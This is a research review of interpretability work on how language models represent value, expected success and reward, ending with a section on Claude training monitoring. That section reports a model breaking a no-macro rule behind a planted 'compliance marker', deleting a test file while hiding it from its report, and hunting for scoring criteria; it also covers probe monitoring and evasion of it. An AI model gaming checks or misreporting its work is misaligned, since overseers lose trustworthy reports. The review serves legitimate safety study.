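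Jiang and colleagues have some indirect evidence against the idea that the value axis tracks approval. From the same games, they built a second direction, called the boundary axis, by comparing the whole paragraph after the first +1 with the whole paragraph that earned it. After DPO, the preferred word scored higher on the boundary axis wherever it appeared, including in the user's list of options. On the value axis, it scored higher only in the model's own reply. In the user's list, the share of trials in which it scored highest on the value axis rose only from 19.3% to 20.2%.

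Steering gave a similar contrast. When the researchers pushed an option in the user's list up along the boundary axis, the model picked it 44.1% of the time instead of 37.7%. Pushing it up along the value axis did not increase how often the model picked it. They conclude that the boundary axis tracks how likely something is to please the user, and that the value axis tracks the assistant's confidence in its own work. The evidence supports the second claim better than the first, because a direction could make a word more appealing to the model without having anything to do with the user's approval.

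The remaining possibility is that the axis makes the model continue whatever it is doing. Such a direction could suppress words like "Wait" without representing any judgment of the work. Other kinds of steering can also affect backtracking. In *Reasoning finetuning repurposes latent representations*, Ward, Lin and colleagues computed a backtracking direction from a base model's hidden states, and steering with it made the reasoning model trained from that base backtrack. They designed the direction to produce backtracking, so its success doesn't show that it represents value.

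In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) more directly compared confidence with the tendency to keep reasoning. They studied three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models at the points where each model proposed an answer. The models often kept checking after they had an answer. They proposed answers about eight times per attempt on average, although about 87% of attempts contained only one distinct answer.

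Cheng and colleagues built two directions. For the confidence direction, they interrupted the model after each proposal, asked for a rating from 0 to 9, and subtracted the average hidden state for low ratings from the average for high ratings. For the commitment direction, they subtracted the average hidden state at earlier proposals from the average at the last proposal, where the model stopped. They steered each model up and down along both directions. The table shows the difference between steering up and steering down, first in the probability that the next word is a backtracking word and then in the stated rating.

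| Model | Backtracking, confidence direction | Backtracking, commitment direction | Rating, confidence direction | Rating, commitment direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.59 | 0.56 | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.65 | 0.64 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.74 | 0.81 | 6.1 | 0.6 |

Both directions controlled backtracking about equally well, but only the confidence direction had much effect on the rating. The two were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.03. A model can therefore be more inclined to stop and accept its answer without stating much more confidence in it. Cheng and colleagues also saw models settle on an answer while remarking on how long they had spent, which looks more like giving up than confidence.

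The value axis behaves more like the confidence direction, since steering along it changes both backtracking and stated confidence. A mere habit of carrying on is therefore unlikely to explain all of the results. The two studies used different models, though, so they don't show how far the value axis and the confidence direction overlap. The value axis might also reflect more than confidence. *How's it going?* (Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, 2026) reports that a related axis from maze-trained models distinguishes right answers from wrong ones even at similar levels of confidence. Jiang and colleagues did not run that test on their axis.

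Steering along a direction also doesn't show that the model ordinarily uses it. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a different direction, which separates good from bad outcomes in a text maze. In the maze, a wind carries the player onto a tile worth +15 or −15 points, sometimes after a warning that names the tile. Pushing Qwen3-4B's hidden state along this direction, about as far as a warning about the −15 tile moves it, changed 3.8% of moves, while equally strong pushes in random directions changed at most 1%.

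But removing the direction had almost no effect on how the model responded to the warnings. A measure of how differently it moved after good and bad warnings was 0.313 normally and 0.303 with the direction removed. The model could respond to the direction without relying on it at that layer. In Qwen3-8B, the model that Jiang and colleagues studied, the maze direction also didn't improve predictions of the remaining points beyond what simpler facts such as position and progress already provided.

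Jiang and colleagues steered Qwen in both directions along the value axis but did not remove the axis. A further experiment could remove it while Qwen works on AIME problems and check whether Qwen still backtracks when an attempt starts to fail. If Qwen still backtracks, it may normally rely on some other signal, or on another copy of the same one.

The evidence best supports describing the axis as the model's confidence that its current attempt meets the task's requirements, though Jiang and colleagues are cautious about how far even this extends. Nearly all of their experiments used one 8-billion-parameter model, and they don't know whether larger models track value in the same way or whether the signal comes from initial or later training. They also chose tests where they had strong expectations about the result, so they can't yet describe the full range of conditions that raise or lower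 the score. A model's belief about its current value has no precise definition, and the axis could reasonably be built in many ways. This version may partly reflect features specific to the guessing games used to build it, and the boundary axis, which came from the same games, behaved differently.

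## Neurons that track expected success and surprise

The value axis in Qwen3-8B is a direction that can involve every number in the hidden state. Xu and colleagues looked for similar information in a much smaller set of numbers. They report that fewer than 1% of the hidden state's numbers, which they call value neurons, are enough to predict whether an answer will be right. Another small group, which they call dopamine neurons, predicts how much each paragraph of an answer changes the value.

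"Neuron" here means one coordinate of the hidden state. The word usually means a unit inside a layer that adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, scaled by how active the unit is, as in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). Each coordinate is a running total of contributions from many such units, so setting one to zero removes a little of what every earlier layer has added.

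### A probe trained on its own later forecasts

The value probe is a small network that reads the hidden state at one layer and outputs a forecast V(s) of the final score. Xu and colleagues trained it by temporal-difference learning, which pushes each forecast towards the next one. The error at each token is

δ_t = γV(s_t) − V(s_{t−1})

and at the end of the answer it is r − V(s_T), where *r* is the actual score. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count, with 1 meaning that they count fully. Training minimises the sum of the squared errors. With γ = 1, a forecast of 0.6 followed by one of 0.5 adds 0.01 to the sum. A last forecast of 0.5 on an answer that turns out right adds 0.25. The outcome enters only at the end, and training passes it back to earlier forecasts.

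Xu and colleagues prefer this method because a probe trained directly on the final score could rely on fixed facts about the question, but their formula doesn't rule that out. Suppose a model has a 0.7 chance of answering a question correctly, and γ = 1. A probe that forecasts 0.7 at every token makes no error until the end, where its expected squared error is 0.21. A probe that follows the true value also has an expected total squared error of 0.21, because its errors are uncorrelated and add up to the gap between the first forecast and the final score. The formula as written therefore doesn't favor a probe that follows the answer's progress. Temporal-difference methods usually avoid this problem by holding the later forecast fixed while they adjust the earlier one.

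### From thousands of coordinates to a few dozen

The probe's first layer multiplies each coordinate by a set of weights. To find the value neurons, Xu and colleagues summed the absolute values of each coordinate's weights and removed the coordinates with the smallest totals. They then measured how well the reduced probe predicted correctness from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Qwen-2.5-7B has 3,584 coordinates at each layer, so keeping 1% leaves about 36.

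Their main example is Qwen-2.5-14B-SimpleRL-Zoo, a model trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In layers 2–4, the AUROC on GSM8K and MATH500 (500 problems from MATH) did not fall significantly as they removed more than 99% of the coordinates. They found the same pattern in Llama, Phi and other Qwen models, and on science questions, coding tasks and tasks that require following exact instructions.

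The AUROC at the start of an answer was only moderate. One probe, trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers to MATH500 and tested on GSM8K, reached 0.692. At the last token of the finished answer, the AUROC stayed mostly above 0.8 across a wide range of pruning levels for four models on Minerva Math, a set of quantitative problems. Xu and colleagues conclude that value neurons carry reward information throughout an answer, but these tests cover only the start, where the probe can only estimate the value of the prompt, and the end, where there is nothing left to forecast.

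The pruning results show that a few dozen coordinates are enough for this level of prediction, but it is less clear that other coordinates would do worse. Xu and colleagues argue that a few coordinates could hold all the relevant information because the chance of success is a single number, but a direction spread across all 3,584 coordinates also yields a single number. If success shifts most coordinates slightly, a probe trained on 36 coordinates chosen at random might do nearly as well. Comparing the value neurons with many such random sets would show how concentrated the information is.

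### Surprise within an answer

To train the second probe, Xu and colleagues split each answer into paragraphs and estimated each paragraph's prediction error by repeatedly generating continuations from its start and its end. At the end of the last paragraph, they used the answer's actual score instead of an estimate.

The probe learned to predict these errors from the hidden states within each paragraph. The researchers subtracted each coordinate's average over the whole response, divided by its standard deviation, and then averaged the result over the paragraph. This removes differences in scale between coordinates, but it also makes a paragraph's score depend partly on tokens the model wrote later, so the score is not strictly based on a partial answer.

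They trained the probe only on paragraphs that appeared to change the value by more than 0.3, because smaller changes are hard to distinguish from sampling noise. Even so, with ten continuations at each boundary, sampling noise would make a paragraph that left the value at exactly 0.5 appear to change it by more than 0.3 about 12% of the time.

The names come from experiments on monkeys. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reports that a monkey's dopamine cells at first fired more when it received juice. After the monkey learned that a light came before the juice, the cells fired at the light instead. If no juice followed, their activity dipped, as one would expect if the cells signal prediction errors. Neuroscientists have not entirely settled on that account. The Transmitter's *reward learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* reports that recent findings do not "totally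 rule out" a rival theory in which dopamine signals whether one event caused another.

Xu and colleagues use "value" and "dopamine" as analogies for what the coordinates predict, without claiming a biological correspondence. Dopamine also helps animals learn, whereas a language model's weights stay fixed while it writes an answer.

The paper's main example of a dopamine neuron is coordinate 1517 in layer 5 of the 14-billion-parameter model. In a case of positive surprise, the model began with low expected success but solved the problem. The coordinate's value rose sharply around the 300th token, when the model derived a key conclusion. It fell back to a fairly low level while the reasoning went steadily, then rose again near the end as the model computed the final answer.

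In one case of negative surprise, the model began with high expected success but failed. It set up the problem correctly within the first 400 tokens, then made a mistake between the 400th and 600th tokens, where the coordinate dropped.

The drop fits a prediction error well, but the second rise in the successful case is harder to explain. If the key conclusion had already made success likely and the remaining steps were predictable, the final answer should have caused little surprise. A trained monkey's dopamine cells, for example, respond to the light that predicts juice but not to the expected juice. The coordinate may instead rise whenever the model states an important result, which would explain both peaks. One test would be whether it also rises when the model confidently states a wrong result.

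The same coordinate was among the top 50 in its layer on Minerva Math, where it again rose in a successful example and dropped in a failed one. Broader results were weaker. For Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo on MATH500, the mean rank correlation across all layers and three training runs was 0.281 with the 0.3 threshold, 0.152 with a threshold of 0.1, and 0.193 with a threshold of 0.4. Individual layers may have considerably higher correlations than the average, but the two clear curves shouldn't be taken as typical.

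### Setting the value neurons to zero

The most striking results come from an experiment in which Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons in one layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo to zero while the model worked on MATH500. For comparison, they zeroed the same share of coordinates chosen in other ways: at random, by a probe trained to predict the next token, by the size of the weights that write to each coordinate, and by Wanda, a method for finding weights that a network can do without. The table gives accuracy in per cent; the unmodified model scored 75.2%.

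| Layer | Value neurons | Random | Next-token probe | Largest weights | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 | 76.4 | 74.6 | 74.8 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 | 76.8 | 61.6 | 48.2 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 | 77.4 | 75.4 | 67.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 75.0 | 73.4 |
| Average | 20.3 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 71.6 | 65.8 |

With 500 problems, each accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about 2 points, so most of the differences in the random and next-token columns could be chance. The losses from zeroing value neurons are far too large to be chance, so the model's accuracy clearly depends on these neurons.

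It is unclear whether these neurons matter *because* they carry value. A model that lost only its estimate of success should make worse decisions about when to check its work, change approach or stop, but it should still be able to add fractions and solve easy problems at the first attempt. With the intervention in layer 5, the model got only about 6 of the 500 problems right, which suggests it could no longer write a coherent solution. By comparison, when Jiang and colleagues pushed Qwen3-8B in either direction along the value axis, the model changed how often it backtracked but kept writing solutions.

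Xu and colleagues offer some evidence that the damage is selective. Zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 lowered accuracy by 38.2 points on MATH500, 40.2 on GSM8K and 16.0 on ARC's science questions. In two tests of factual recall, accuracy rose by 3.6 points on PopQA and fell by 3.0 on EntityQuestions.

Answer length could explain much of this contrast, since a mathematics solution usually needs many steps while a factual answer may be a single name. If zeroing the coordinates caused an error that ruins the answer once every 500 tokens on average, about 55% of 300-token solutions would avoid such an error, compared with 99% of five-token answers. A better test would include long tasks that need little reasoning, such as copying out a passage, and reasoning questions with very short answers.

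Layer 2 was also where zeroing did the least harm on MATH500. Repeating the factual questions in layer 5 would be more informative, because general damage would be hard to reconcile with factual recall surviving there. Even then, the result would only separate reasoning from recall. A model can succeed or fail at either, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues could predict success on trivia from hidden states, so a general estimate of success should be present on factual questions too.

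Another experiment tested whether value neurons affect dopamine neurons. In the 14-billion-parameter model, Xu and colleagues zeroed the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers, which shifted the peaks and troughs of coordinate 1517, a dopamine neuron. Zeroing a random 20% barely changed them. But zeroing value neurons could disrupt the whole model and so change many later coordinates. To establish a specific link, the experiment would need to show that dopamine neurons change more than other coordinates do.

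### A control for unusually large values

Xu and colleagues call their intervention results preliminary and name two possible confounds. A probe trained on different answers might select different coordinates, and the selected coordinates might overlap with ones that have unusually large values. They also credit Nell Watson's independent, pre-registered replication with improving their understanding of the results.

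Large values are a serious concern because removing a few of them can cripple a language model. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes "massive activations", values above 100 that are at least 1,000 times the median size in the hidden state. They occur in a few fixed coordinates, at a few tokens, and hardly vary with the input. Earlier experiments found that setting them to zero severely damages a model, while replacing them with their average does little harm, so the model evidently uses them as constants. A constant value can't carry information about how an answer is going, but removing it may still make the model fail.

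Random coordinates are a poor control for outliers, because a random 1% sample will miss all of them about 97% of the time if a layer has three. Xu and colleagues therefore added controls that zeroed massive activations and other known outliers. None of these lowered accuracy nearly as much as zeroing value neurons did. Zeroing massive activations left MATH500 accuracy at 76.0%. The most harmful control lowered it to 65.8% by zeroing "rogue dimensions", which are coordinates large enough to dominate comparisons between hidden states.

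These controls are good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, but only for layer 2. The researchers didn't run them in any other layer, including layer 5, where accuracy fell to 1.2%. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that massive activations emerge only after a few initial layers. *House of Cards* (2024) traced them to layer 2 in one example, and *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that they emerge at one identifiable layer and stay very similar in later ones. If that layer comes after layer 2 in Qwen-2.5-7B, zeroing massive activations in layer 2 should do nothing, while the same control in layer 5 could greatly reduce accuracy.

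Replacing each value neuron's activation with its average instead of zero would best separate the effect of lost information from general damage to the model. For example, a neuron's activation might usually be near 50 and vary by about 1 depending on how the answer is going. Setting it to 50 removes only the information about the answer, while setting it to zero also removes the constant and moves the activation about 50 standard deviations from its usual value. The few tokens with massive activations should have their own averages, because an average over all tokens would erase their large values.

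If accuracy stayed near 75% with the coordinates held at their averages, the original collapse would have come from removing those constant values. If accuracy still fell sharply, the variation in these coordinates would matter, and researchers would next need to test whether it represents value. They could copy the coordinates from a promising attempt into a failing one, as Kumaran and colleagues did with stored confidence, and check whether the model becomes less likely to backtrack. As a further control, they could zero equally large coordinates that the value probe ranked as unimportant.

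### Overlap across datasets and related models

Xu and colleagues also measured how much the coordinates picked by different probes overlap, dividing the number that two sets share by the number that appear in either set. In layer 3 of the 14-billion-parameter model, the overlap among value neurons from GSM8K, MATH500 and ARC was above chance at every pruning level, and it rose sharply when only the top few coordinates remained.

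They then compared the original Qwen-2.5-7B with SimpleRL-Zoo and PPO-Zero, two models that other researchers had trained from it with reinforcement learning. With 99% of coordinates removed, the original model's value neurons had an overlap of 0.283 with SimpleRL-Zoo's and 0.290 with PPO-Zero's, compared with 0.005 by chance. For two sets of 36, an overlap of 0.283 means about 16 shared coordinates. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't seem to have created most of these neurons. The original model had learned only from text, without a final score to predict.

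But the positions would also be stable if the probe gave more weight to coordinates with large values, since these values occur in the same few coordinates whatever the input and could easily survive further training. The probe might do this because, in plain gradient descent, the weight on an input changes in proportion to that input's size, and the value probe, unlike the dopamine probe, reads hidden states without rescaling them.

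There is some evidence that probes of this kind do not simply pick the largest coordinates. If they did, the next-token probe should have picked many of the same coordinates as the value probe, but its overlap with the value neurons was only 0.7%, barely above the 0.5% expected by chance. The two probes had very different tasks, though, so a closer comparison would be to train the same value probe on shuffled labels and see which coordinates it selects.

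### Predicting success and guiding search

Reading value neurons before the model answers could help decide how much computation to use on a problem. Using the Llama probe trained on MATH500, Xu and colleagues compared value neurons with other ways to predict success on GSM8K. The value neurons had the highest AUROC, at 0.692, compared with 0.640 for Llama's stated confidence and 0.641 for the direction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues proposed. Question length alone reached 0.661, so the value neurons may have mostly reflected how hard the question looked.

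An earlier version of the paper compared predictions with Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo's success rate over 32 attempts at each MATH500 problem. The rank correlation was 0.47 for value neurons and 0.46 for a probe of the whole hidden state, compared with 0.08 for the model's stated confidence. This supports the claim that a small set of neurons can match the full probe, but it adds no evidence that those neurons track how an individual attempt is going.

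The search experiment bears more directly on that. In guided search, a model tries alternative next steps, and a scorer is used to select which to pursue. Xu and colleagues used the dopamine probe as the scorer, again training it on MATH500 and testing it on GSM8K. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 94.4% right, compared with 90.7% both when it always took its most probable next token and when choices were random. With an "implicit" process reward model, which learns to score steps from final outcomes alone, it got 92.8%. On the full GSM8K test set of 1,319 problems, the 1.6-point gap between the two scorers would be about 21 problems, or a little under two standard errors if the results were independent.

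Because the alternatives belong to the same question, the gain of 3.7 points over random choice is better evidence that these hidden states carry information about a particular attempt than the confidence results are. But the gain doesn't require a separate signal for surprise, because alternatives that continue the same partial answer share the same starting value, so ranking them by prediction error gives the same order as ranking by value.

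## Maze training and a general representation of doing well or badly

Xu and colleagues' value neurons mostly seem to exist before reinforcement learning. In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov asked more generally whether reward training creates an internal signal of success or uses an existing one. They trained language models on rewards attached to meaningless symbols, then looked for the internal direction that the rewards had acted on. They conclude that reward training uses a direction the model already has. A version presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 is titled *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*.

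### A maze without good or bad words

Earlier work had found that training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in general. But insecure code already has bad associations in models' training text, so those experiments can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the associations. The researchers therefore filled a grid maze with three emoji of office supplies: a triangular ruler, a card index and a receipt. They call the rewarded ruler "Gold", the punished card index "Mold" and the nearly neutral receipt "Path", but the models never see these names. *functional-wellbeing*, a replication by Africa, an outside researcher, lists the rewards as +20 for Gold, −10 for Mold and −0.1 for each step on Path.

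The model plays the maze by text. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), a philosophical review of research on pleasure-like and pain-like states in language models, reproduces one of the prompts. The prompt gives the player's position and the tile in each of the four directions, and the model is asked to reply with only N, E, S or W. A tile turns into Mold once the player has visited it, so the player can't retrace its path. The reward does not appear in the conversation and affects the model only by changing its weights.

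The main model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has 4 billion parameters. The effects persisted when the researchers used other model sizes and families, models with no assistant training, and a different reinforcement learning algorithm. They also persisted whether the researchers trained all the weights or only a small added set (a method called LoRA), and when they swapped which emoji earned the reward and which the punishment. Han considers this swap the most important control.

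### Two vectors or one axis

To find the direction, the researchers took the hidden state at the token where the model chose its last move and averaged it separately for moves onto Gold, Mold and Path. Calling these averages *a*, the two vectors are

v_Gold = a_Gold − (a_Mold + a_Path)/2

v_Mold = a_Mold − (a_Gold + a_Path)/2

In the trained model, the vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of about −0.85. The researchers take this as a sign that Gold and Mold are two ends of one scale.

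Some of that opposition comes from the formula. If the three averages were equally far apart, with no scale connecting them, the cosine would still be −0.5. A reader on the forum LessWrong asked how to interpret the result, since both comparisons included Path moves. Han replied that the Path average lies somewhere between the other two, though the three form a triangle more than a straight line. He added that the vectors still point in opposite directions when only the Path average is subtracted from each. This second point is a good answer, because equally spaced averages would then give a cosine of +0.5.

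The baseline of −0.5 also matters for the replication, because Africa found a cosine of −0.86 with Qwen3-14B but only −0.54 with Qwen3-4B, close to what equal spacing would give. Qwen3-14B had a cosine of +0.15 after 100 training steps, so the opposition developed during training. Llama-3.1-8B, which never mastered the maze, ended at +0.09. Africa suggests that the axis appears in models that master the task, but three models are too few to establish this.

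### Steering on unrelated tasks

The researchers next added the vectors to the model's hidden states while it answered questions about its experience and about the emoji. Another language model rated the tone of the answers. Adding v_Gold made them more positive, and adding v_Mold made them more negative.

The researchers measured confidence on factual questions with a version of Kadavath and colleagues' P(True). Adding v_Mold lowered the probability of "True", while adding v_Gold raised it. Adding v_Mold also made the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones. On GSM8K word problems, adding v_Mold caused what the researchers call pathological backtracking, in which the model interrupted sound reasoning with a run of "Wait", "no" and "Let me recalculate". Subtracting a vector had the opposite effect on confidence and refusal.

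When v_Mold feeds directly into the model's output, it promotes words for failure and impossibility. A vector that simply made negative words more likely could produce all four effects. It would darken the tone of the answers, and it could also favour "False" over "True", start refusals with "I can't", and insert "no" into the middle of a calculation, after which the model has to carry on from what it has written. The neutral maze shows that the vectors didn't pick up this negativity from the words in the maze, but they may still represent nothing more than negativity.

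The researchers compared the maze axis with a measure of emotional tone. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic had developed a method for deriving a vector for each of 171 emotions from short stories. The main dimension along which such vectors vary runs roughly from unpleasant to pleasant. Gold and Mold fell on the expected sides of it, but Williams notes that the cosine between this dimension and the maze axis was only 0.12. This means that about 1.4% of the axis's squared length (0.12² ≈ 0.014) lies along the emotional dimension. The axis therefore represents more than emotional tone, at least as measured with the stories. But a strong push along the axis also gives a small push towards pleasant or unpleasant text, which might be enough to change the tone of an answer.

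Steering with the vector after removing that component would show how much of the effect depends on it. Asking whether the answer is *incorrect*, as Jiang and colleagues did with the value axis, would test whether the vector simply favours "False".

### What the untrained model already had

Han and colleagues tested the untrained model in two ways. They built vectors from its own hidden states in the maze, and these separated pleasant from unpleasant emotions only slightly. The trained model's axis also failed to distinguish Gold from Mold in the untrained model's hidden states, as expected before either emoji had been linked to reward. Maze training therefore created the link between these emoji and the axis.

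The researchers then added the trained model's vectors to the untrained model. Its tone, confidence, backtracking and refusals changed in the same ways. The untrained model's hidden states were also further along the axis towards Gold for right answers than for wrong ones on mathematics and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Similar effects appeared in models trained only to continue text. These results are the main evidence that the axis existed before the maze training.

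The steering result doesn't show that the model normally recorded its progress along this vector before maze training. The training presumably changes little about how the model turns hidden states into words, so a vector that promotes "impossible" after training should also promote it before training, even if the untrained model doesn't normally use that vector to record progress.

The correctness result addresses that gap because it concerns the untrained model's hidden states. On GSM8K, however, Williams reports that the researchers told the model "That's right" or "That's wrong" and read the axis immediately afterwards. A direction that responded only to the tone of those words would produce the same result. It is also less surprising that the axis separates right from wrong answers at similar levels of confidence if the model has just been told which answers are right. Reading the axis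 before any feedback, or giving false feedback on half the problems, would be more informative.

Evidence from other models suggests that a representation like this exists before reward training. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Berg and Kaiser on OLMo, a family of models with published training checkpoints. Directions for good and bad states hardly changed from the base model through supervised training and preference training. But OLMo-2-32B's choices barely depended on this information until preference training. If that pattern is general, a model may learn the representation from text and learn to act on it later, so the answer to "created or recruited" could differ between the representation and its use.

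It is also unclear how much the maze result depends on reward. Han argues from the swapped emoji that the effects come from the reward itself. But the effects largely persisted when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given examples and needs no reward. The effects may instead come from learning to head for one tile and avoid another, which both methods teach. Jiang and colleagues' finding that preference-trained words rose on their value axis also fits this explanation.

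Han goes further and suggests that models use the axis "in order to learn what to do", but allows that it may be only part of what reward acts on. The experiments don't establish that learning depends on the axis, since a model might learn the maze by other means and shift along the axis as a side effect. Suppressing the axis throughout maze training would test this, because a model that still learned the maze just as quickly wouldn't have needed it.

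### Functional welfare without feeling

The researchers call the direction a functional welfare axis. They define functional welfare as an estimate of how well or badly a system is doing relative to its goals. The word "functional" limits the claim to behaviour, and they state that they make no claim about consciousness, experience or moral status.

Williams gives good reasons to distinguish this estimate from pleasure and pain, even setting feeling aside. A calm chess player can follow who is winning without enjoying or minding it. People often become more anxious as they get closer to what they want, and an unexpected pleasant smell involves no goal. Williams also suggests testing whether the axis tracks how well someone else is doing when the model is only watching. If it does, the axis would represent success in general rather than only the model's own.

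A reader asked whether the trained model regards itself as seeking Gold. Han had written some of the questions with this in mind but found the results unclear, and doubts that the model likes the Gold emoji outside the maze. The model's "goal" may therefore be only a habit of choosing certain moves in one kind of prompt.

Jhaveri and colleagues object that the definition makes functional welfare too easy to attribute. Knowing that a model represents itself as failing doesn't tell anyone whether it will cheat, give up or try again. They would include those reactions in the definition. But the narrower definition is easier to use for predicting how an answer will be judged, because researchers can compare an estimate of success with the actual result. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* argues that the axis mixes a record of failure with exaggerated reactions to it. Steering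 a failing model towards Gold might make it calmer by making it believe it has succeeded.

In another objection on LessWrong, a commenter who co-wrote an ICML paper critical of AI welfare research argued that the steering results show researchers can alter a model until it satisfies whatever measure of welfare they have chosen. This is a reason not to treat steered answers about happiness as evidence of welfare. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the axis tracks success, because measurements taken without steering also support that claim.

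### A past reward is not a forecast

The maze study shows that a small set of rewards can become linked to a direction with effects far outside the task. This adds to the work on the value axis, which began with games full of ordinary language. The study is much weaker evidence about whether a model predicts how an unfinished answer will turn out.

The vectors come from the point where the model chooses its last move. The prompt lists the neighbouring tiles, so the model already has the information needed to determine where it will land. Williams concludes that if the axis represents value at all, it represents the value of an outcome that has happened or is about to.

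The maze could also test whether the model predicts future reward. A player certain to reach Gold in five moves can expect almost 20 points, nearly the same as a player one move away. A signal for value should therefore rise when the route to Gold becomes secure and then stay almost level, whereas a signal for reward received, or about to be received, should stay low until the last move. Han said he didn't know whether the vectors track the total reward of a whole path, but he expected them to separate high totals from low ones. That separation wouldn't show that the model is predicting, because a total can be calculated from the moves already made.

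Backtracking could be a sign of forecasting if a low reading on the axis makes the model abandon an approach it expects to fail. Williams considers this possible but points out that the researchers did not find separate values for the options the model was choosing between. A later experiment by Gilg and colleagues, which Williams describes, comes closer to finding such values. They found a direction that tracked how much a model preferred each of two tasks, and steering along it changed which task Gemma 3 27B chose. But removing the direction left the model's ordinary choices essentially unchanged, and steering had no effect in a larger Qwen model.

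Jhaveri and colleagues rebuilt the maze axis in Gemma 3 27B and measured the model's hidden states along it without steering. In one test, the user made ordinary requests and rejected four answers in a row, whatever their quality. Compared with conversations that had the same requests but no such rejection, the hidden states moved towards the Mold end, and another model's rating of Gemma's frustration rose by 4.25 points on a ten-point scale. The difficulty of the requests can't explain the shift, because they were the same in both conditions. The user's disapproval evidently moves the hidden states along the axis by itself, so it is hard to read the axis as a pure measure of correctness.

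But here too, the researchers read the axis after the verdict. A user could instead announce a rule at the start, such as rejecting any answer that contains a semicolon, and the researchers could read the axis just after the model writes a semicolon. A drop at that point, before the user replies and with the answer otherwise sound, would be evidence that the model expects disapproval.

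## Unspoken awareness of graders during the training of Claude models

Jhaveri and colleagues showed that a user's disapproval can change a model's hidden states even when the model's answers don't deserve it. During training, the grader's approval is what matters. For some coding tasks, the grader includes a second language model as a judge, which reads the work and scores how the model behaved, for example whether it followed the user's instructions. A model can raise that score by behaving better or by making its behaviour look better to the judge.

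Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found signs that the hidden states of two of them represented a grader, usually when the text didn't mention one. This awareness arose during ordinary training, whereas researchers had deliberately made the Nemotron model aware of evaluations.

### Two cases in Claude Mythos Preview

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes two training episodes in which the model seemed to reason about its grader without writing that reasoning down.

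In one case, the task forbade macros and scripts. The model used a macro anyway, then put an unused variable at the top of its script and named it to indicate that no macro had been used. Anthropic has a tool that turns hidden states into short descriptions. For the variable's tokens, these included "compliance marker" and references to possible checkers.

In the other episode, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a different test. The model deleted the file containing that test, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying one. It then reported that the five tests passed but didn't mention the deletion. The descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of the tokens, and just after the deletion they mentioned worry about a penalty for deleting tests. The system prompt had said that most of the reward came from making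 the failing tests pass, so the model didn't have to guess that its work would be scored.

The worry about a penalty looks like a prediction of a bad judgment. The model left the deletion out of its report, as one might expect if it was acting on that prediction, but Anthropic did not test whether the representation affected the model's behaviour in either episode. Anthropic called the phenomenon rare and studied early versions of the model.

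This was also the first model whose hidden states Anthropic monitored on a large scale during training. Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers chose directions, called features, for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored). They regularly sampled training episodes and flagged those where a feature reached the top 1% of a reference set. A Claude model sorted the flagged episodes into groups, and people read the most worrying ones. In one, a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the file system for the scoring criteria, which it eventually found.

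Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes wider monitoring for Mythos 5, a later model. Probes ran on every episode for most of the training that followed the initial learning from text. For both Mythos 5 and the earlier model, Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the monitoring had revealed, but it never used the monitoring scores as a direct training signal. This restriction is sensible because a model rewarded for a low probe score might learn to keep the behaviour and represent it in a form the probe can't read. Fixing flagged tasks could have a little of the same effect, since problems the probes miss tend to remain.

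### How hidden states become descriptions

The tool behind the descriptions is one half of a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how it works. An NLA consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a single hidden state *h*, inserted into its prompt in place of a word, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the hidden state. Calling its attempt ĥ, training minimises

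L = E‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns this by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer ĥ comes to *h*. To measure the result, the researchers used the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average hidden state. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8, so 20% to 40% of the variation in the hidden states did not survive the trip through words.

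Training rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, whether or not they are true or readable. To get readable text, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the verbalizer on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. A penalty in later training helped keep the descriptions readable. They acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases. For example, an NLA might describe the thoughts Claude would expect a model to have.

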